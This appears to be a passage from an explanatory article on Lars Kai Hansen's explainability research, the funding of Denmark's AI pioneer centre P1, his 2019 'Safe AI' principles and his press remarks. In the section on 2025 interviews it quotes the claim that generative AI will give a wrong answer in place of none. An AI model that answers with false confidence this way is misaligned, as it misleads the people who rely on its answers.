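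A network can have highly convex concept regions and still disagree with people about which things are similar. It might keep dogs, wolves and lorries in three perfectly convex regions but put the dogs next to the lorries. Given one of each, it would pick the wolf as the odd one out, while almost everyone would pick the lorry. High convexity is therefore not enough to show that a network has humanlike concepts. To look for a causal link, the 2024 study adjusted the networks' representations to agree better with people and examined what happened to convexity. This kind of experiment can show whether closer agreement makes regions more convex, but not whether people's own concepts are convex, because the task records only which things people find similar.

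### Length and reasoning models

Gjølbye returned to the problem of misleading measurements in a study of language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) traced the path a model's representation takes as it writes, and measured the path's directness by dividing the straight-line distance from start to finish by the distance travelled. After removing the effect of length, they found that harder problems went with more direct paths. Without that correction, harder problems went with less direct paths, because models write more on them and longer paths are normally less direct. For example, a random walk with four times as many steps is only about half as direct.

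The researchers tested 1,500 problems on six pairs of open models, each made up of a model trained to reason and a similar one that was not. In programming, the median correlation between difficulty and corrected directness was 0.41 for the reasoning models and −0.04 for the others. The gap was smaller in mathematics (0.05 against −0.11) and almost disappeared in logic puzzles (0.26 against 0.24), so the word "differently" in the paper's title applies mainly to programming. The study does not show that a more direct path makes a model reason better. Its largest models had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026.

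### Who paid and who did the work

P1 was one of several funders. The acknowledgements of both the PatternLocal paper and the 2023 convexity paper list it separately from Hansen's own project, "Cognitive spaces – Next generation explainability". The Novo Nordisk Foundation funded that project through a 2022 grant to Hansen, which DTU reported in *Lars Kai Hansen receives NNF Data Science Distinguished Investigator Grant*. The grant was not part of the centre's budget, although the foundation also pays for part of P1.

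Both papers also had support from the Danish Data Science Academy, which the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Villum Fonden finance. The convexity research also had support from a project on seed and grain quality and used computing time on LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland. Neither paper lists amounts or specifies which funder paid for which part, so P1 can claim only partial credit for the results. The convexity research may be closer to the Cognitive Spaces grant, whose title resembles Gärdenfors' term "conceptual spaces". The 2024 comparison and the 2026 study should not count as P1 research merely because they continue these lines of research.

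Hansen's contribution to the research is hard to separate from his co-authors'. All eight people who wrote the convexity paper belonged to his section. The idea for PatternLocal, which extends Haufe's correction, came from a Master's thesis. Gjølbye and colleagues thanked four people for their early contributions through that thesis, including Sebastian Weichwald, who now co-leads P1's separate group on causality and explainability.

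## What Hansen has said about the centre's purpose

Hansen commented on P1's purpose in three sentences, split between the funders' announcement of the centre in April 2021 and its opening in March 2022. He has written and spoken at greater length about trustworthy AI in general, starting before the centre existed, and those statements help explain his brief comments on P1.

### The Safe AI principles

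On 10 January 2019, a few months before the funders agreed on the pioneer centre scheme, Hansen wrote a short memo in Danish, *Hvad er Safe AI?* ("What is Safe AI?"; Hansen, 2019). He expected AI to help people treat diseases, drive lorries more safely and predict the effects of policies more precisely. He noted that people around the world were trying to make the technology live up to democratic values and control, and he set out eight technical principles on behalf of DTU Compute. He traced them to his June 2018 article in the Danish weekly *Mandag Morgen*, whose title translates as "Artificial intelligence – doomsday or Safe AI now?".

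| Principle | What a safe system does |
| --- | --- |
| Secure | Passes tests, behaves as its designers planned and withstands attacks by well-informed opponents |
| Self-aware | Knows its own role and uncertainty, and can decline to act |
| Able to keep a secret | Protects privacy by design |
| Clear values | Avoids stereotypes and bias, and understands emotions |
| Social skills | Understands relations between people, and what its user knows and can do |
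| Understands power | Takes account of the context of data and the consequences of its actions |
| Documented | Works transparently and can explain its decisions |
| Open source | Gives access to its methods, code and test results |

Hansen used "self-aware" to mean that the parts of a system should work together on a task and produce a simple overall description of the situation, including how uncertain the system is. An uncertain system could then block a risky action. He took the idea from psychological research on consciousness.

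For the veto, he cited his own 1997 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections. Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. If it passes the 100 scans it is least certain about to a doctor, and those include 30 of the 50 errors, it makes only 20 errors on the remaining 900. Its error rate falls from 5 per cent to about 2 per cent, but a doctor has to read 100 scans. A veto based on the model's own uncertainty cannot catch the remaining 20 errors, because the model was fairly confident about them.

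For privacy, Hansen pointed to differential privacy, a family of methods that add random noise so that researchers can learn about a group without learning about any one person. In a simple version, 1,000 patients are asked whether they have stopped taking their medicine, and each first tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads answer truthfully, while those who get tails toss again and answer yes or no according to the second toss. If 400 patients say yes, about 250 of those answers came from the second toss. The other 150 came from the 500 or so patients who answered truthfully, so roughly 30 per cent of patients have stopped. A "yes" doesn't reveal whether that particular patient has stopped. With only 20 patients, however, the random answers would obscure the true rate, which is a problem for research on rare diseases.

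Hansen wrote that it is possible to ensure that a system's decisions follow a specific set of values, but the research he cited doesn't support so broad a claim. It dealt with narrower problems, such as making a classifier treat groups equally by a chosen measure and removing gender stereotypes from the way a model represents words. Both methods work on a bias that someone has already identified and can measure. A hospital's values also cover questions such as when to stop treatment, for which nobody has such a measure.

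He was also optimistic about explanations. He wrote that, contrary to what most people believed, it is often technically possible to explain an AI system's decisions, so systems can meet the democratic expectations behind the GDPR. He cited the paper that introduced LIME as support. Six years later he co-wrote the PatternLocal paper, which aimed to correct LIME's tendency to credit suppressors falsely. A company that gave a customer an uncorrected explanation could satisfy a demand for one and still mislead the customer.

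Hansen came closest to discussing regulation when he compared AI with accounting. He argued that auditors could examine the methods and effects of a company's or public body's AI system, just as society already demands access to a company's financial and environmental accounts. He also argued that open source code strengthens democratic control and creates trust, and he saw no conflict between open source and business.

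Several of these ideas reappear in the programme of Signals and Decoding, which covers uncertainty, unfamiliar inputs and explanations for a system's users, so Hansen held these interests before P1 existed. Others shared them, and his memo refers readers to Google's 2018 AI principles and to the Partnership on AI, which brings companies and other groups together on responsible AI.

Invest in Denmark's *Denmark paves the way for the implementation of trust by design* presented the principles in English for foreign companies. It was probably published in 2019, since it described measures from that year's national AI strategy as new. In it, Hansen said that users who do not trust a company will not share their data, and that without data there is no AI, "and without AI there is no business". In the memo he had mostly linked trust to openness and democratic control. The commercial argument is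 weaker support for safety, because a company can also win its users' trust with a reassuring design that makes the system no safer.

Invest in Denmark assured companies that the principles were not a "wish list" and rested on methods they could already apply. Such methods existed for testing and some kinds of privacy protection, but not for understanding power. For that, Hansen had proposed knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts like the one Google uses to interpret searches. A knowledge graph can record that a bank employs someone, but a system needs much more than that to predict what will happen if it reports the person for fraud.

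### April 2021

On 13 April 2021, Wenande quoted Hansen in *The Copenhagen Post*. Speaking for DTU, Hansen said that AI must "jell with users and the needs of society". He hoped the centre would contribute to better hospital treatment and provide "needed opportunities", which he did not specify, in the green transition.

Both uses were close to those the Danish National Research Foundation had listed in its press release six days earlier: disease, climate change, biodiversity, energy and infrastructure. Kaj Grønbæk, head of computer science at Aarhus University, gave almost the same examples in the same order when the university announced the centre. Hansen's remark was a little more personal, since he chose two uses instead of repeating the list and put users before either of them.

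Even that emphasis resembled part of the plan. The University of Copenhagen announced that the centre would study how to design AI so that the people who need it accept and understand it. The funders and the university also promised work on the ethics of AI, which Hansen did not mention.

Belongie said more about how AI itself would have to change. He told the University of Copenhagen that the initial hype about large amounts of data and advanced algorithms was starting to fade. He wanted AI's predictions to be explainable because people needed to base important decisions on them. Hansen had worked on explainability for decades, but his comment in *The Copenhagen Post* doesn't mention it. Only one sentence of his is quoted, so the omission more likely reflects the occasion or an editor's cut than a disagreement with Belongie.

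Belongie also made a national argument that Hansen did not. He praised Denmark's well-organised public data, which he said had no equal in the United States, and suggested using it to predict the early stages of breast cancer, monitor endangered species and plan cities. He hoped Danish AI would become a brand, as Danish furniture and architecture already were. The two men's hopes for health care also differed slightly, with Belongie giving an example of early detection, which depends on large registers of data, and Hansen talking about treatment, where a doctor has to decide what to do for one patient.

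### March 2022

When P1 opened on 28 March 2022, DTU Compute published a comment from Hansen, who had a seat in the working group. He said the centre would focus on "human-AI collaboration" and was therefore "perfectly aligned" with DTU's strategy, "Technology for People". He also called it "fantastic" that Denmark was investing in a "broadly founded" AI centre and had attracted "an outstanding leader like Serge Belongie".

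Much of DTU Compute's article matches the University of Copenhagen's press release word for word. Both quote Belongie, but DTU Compute's article quotes Hansen in place of the chairman of the National Research Foundation and the keynote speaker. Hansen's comment was therefore written for, or at least chosen by, a department that wanted to present the centre as a success for DTU, which explains why he mentioned DTU's strategy. The other speakers were also promoting the centre, and people at a launch are unlikely to dwell on what could go wrong. Their comments are best read as a record of what each speaker wanted the public to associate with P1.

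Jens Kehlet Nørskov, the foundation's chairman, said Denmark must help develop AI and ensure it is "ethically responsible". Belongie called the challenges messy and "deeply human", not just a matter of "big data and bigger models". He wanted technology to work alongside social science, journalism, public policy and participatory design, in which a system's future users help design it.

The keynote speaker was Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, then a technical fellow for AI at LinkedIn. He argued that the next obstacle to using AI widely for people's benefit was "not technological but societal and human". He called for AI that people can trust and for participatory governance, which gives people affected by AI a say in how it is run. He said Denmark was well placed for both because of its trust in democratic institutions and its tradition of human-centred design.

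All four put people at the centre, but they had different people in mind. Hansen's "human-AI collaboration" is about a person working with a system, for example a doctor who reads an EEG with a model's help and needs to know when to overrule it. A hospital's doctors could work very well with the model without anyone consulting the patients. Participatory governance would also include patients, who might have a say in whether the hospital should use the model at all, how many missed seizures are acceptable and who answers for a mistake.

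Hansen's comment does not mention governance or ethics, but he may still have considered them important, since he had called for audits and democratic control in 2019. That year he also wrote that AI should understand its users' knowledge and limitations and communicate with them in a way that builds trust, which is probably close to what he meant by collaboration three years later.

"Human-AI collaboration" was too narrow a description of P1, though. It is not the named theme of any of the seven collaboratories, and some of their subjects, such as learning theory, have little direct connection to it. The phrase fits Hansen's own group better, since Signals and Decoding proposed explanations that a doctor could use while treating a patient.

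### Explanations in the user's language

The Cognitive Spaces project, for which Hansen received his grant in October 2022, gives a better idea of the collaboration he wanted. According to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's project summary, *Cognitive spaces*, researchers had worked hard to find out how machine learning models work but paid less attention to communicating what they found. The project would tailor explanations to particular groups of users and let algorithms "speak the user's language".

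The plan was to align the representations a network learns with human-made knowledge graphs. A medical graph might link "pneumonia" to "lung infection", and both to the signs a radiologist looks for in an X-ray. If researchers could match patterns inside the network to entries in the graph, the system could describe a finding to a radiologist by its signs and to the patient as an infection. A heat map of important pixels would give both of them the same image, which the patient could probably do little with.

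This approach has a risk that attribution does not. The network may have learned a pattern that people have no word for, and the nearest entry in the graph would then give the user a familiar but wrong explanation of it. Such an error is harder to notice when the explanation suits the user well.

### Interviews in 2025

Hansen spoke to the press about explainability again when his section's convexity study appeared in *Nature Communications*. Jensen (2025) reported the results for DTU on 2 July in *Peeking inside AI brains*, and Busch (2025) interviewed Hansen and Lenka Tětková for the Danish site ScienceNews on 30 October in *Inside an AI mind*. Neither article mentions P1, so Hansen's comments are evidence of his views on AI but not of what he thought the centre was for.

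He told Busch that AI models "perform brilliantly in familiar territory but can fail spectacularly" in unexpected situations. He said their limited ability to generalise was behind the debate over whether people can trust AI outside controlled environments. Tětková added that generative AI will "rather give a wrong answer than none at all", unlike the system in Hansen's 2019 memo, which declines to answer when it should. Hansen does not take a position on catastrophic risk from advanced AI, or on how to align such systems with human goals, in any of these statements from 2019 to 2025.

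Hansen also told Busch that, besides reporting what a network has learned and how well, researchers must explain where in the network it learned this and how certain the result is. A model can assign high confidence to an answer even when the explanation of that answer is uncertain. LIME, for example, uses random samples, so a second run on the same image can give a different explanation. A doctor can take a patch of the image seriously if it comes out as the most important in 95 runs out of 100, but if it does so in only 40, the doctor should know that before acting on it.

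Hansen's claims about convexity went further than the evidence. He told Jensen that convexity "might be a useful indicator" of how well a model will learn a task. By October he was telling Busch that measuring it in advance gives researchers "a way of knowing which models are best prepared", before they spend weeks or months on training. The 2023 version of the study had found only weak correlations between a class's convexity and how well the network later recognised it. If both quantities follow a bell curve, correlations of that size mean the more convex of two classes would be recognised better about 57 or 58 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Busch's own summary, that models with higher convexity "almost always" did better, is even further from those figures.

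The 2025 comment that most resembles Hansen's launch statements may not be his. Busch quoted him as saying that machines which think in more comprehensible ways are "vital for building trust and collaboration" in health care, education and public service. Four months earlier, Jensen's article for DTU had attributed nearly the same words to Tětková. Busch may have taken them from that article and misattributed them, or the two researchers may have prepared the statement together. The attribution to Tětková is better supported because it came first and was published by the researchers' own university.
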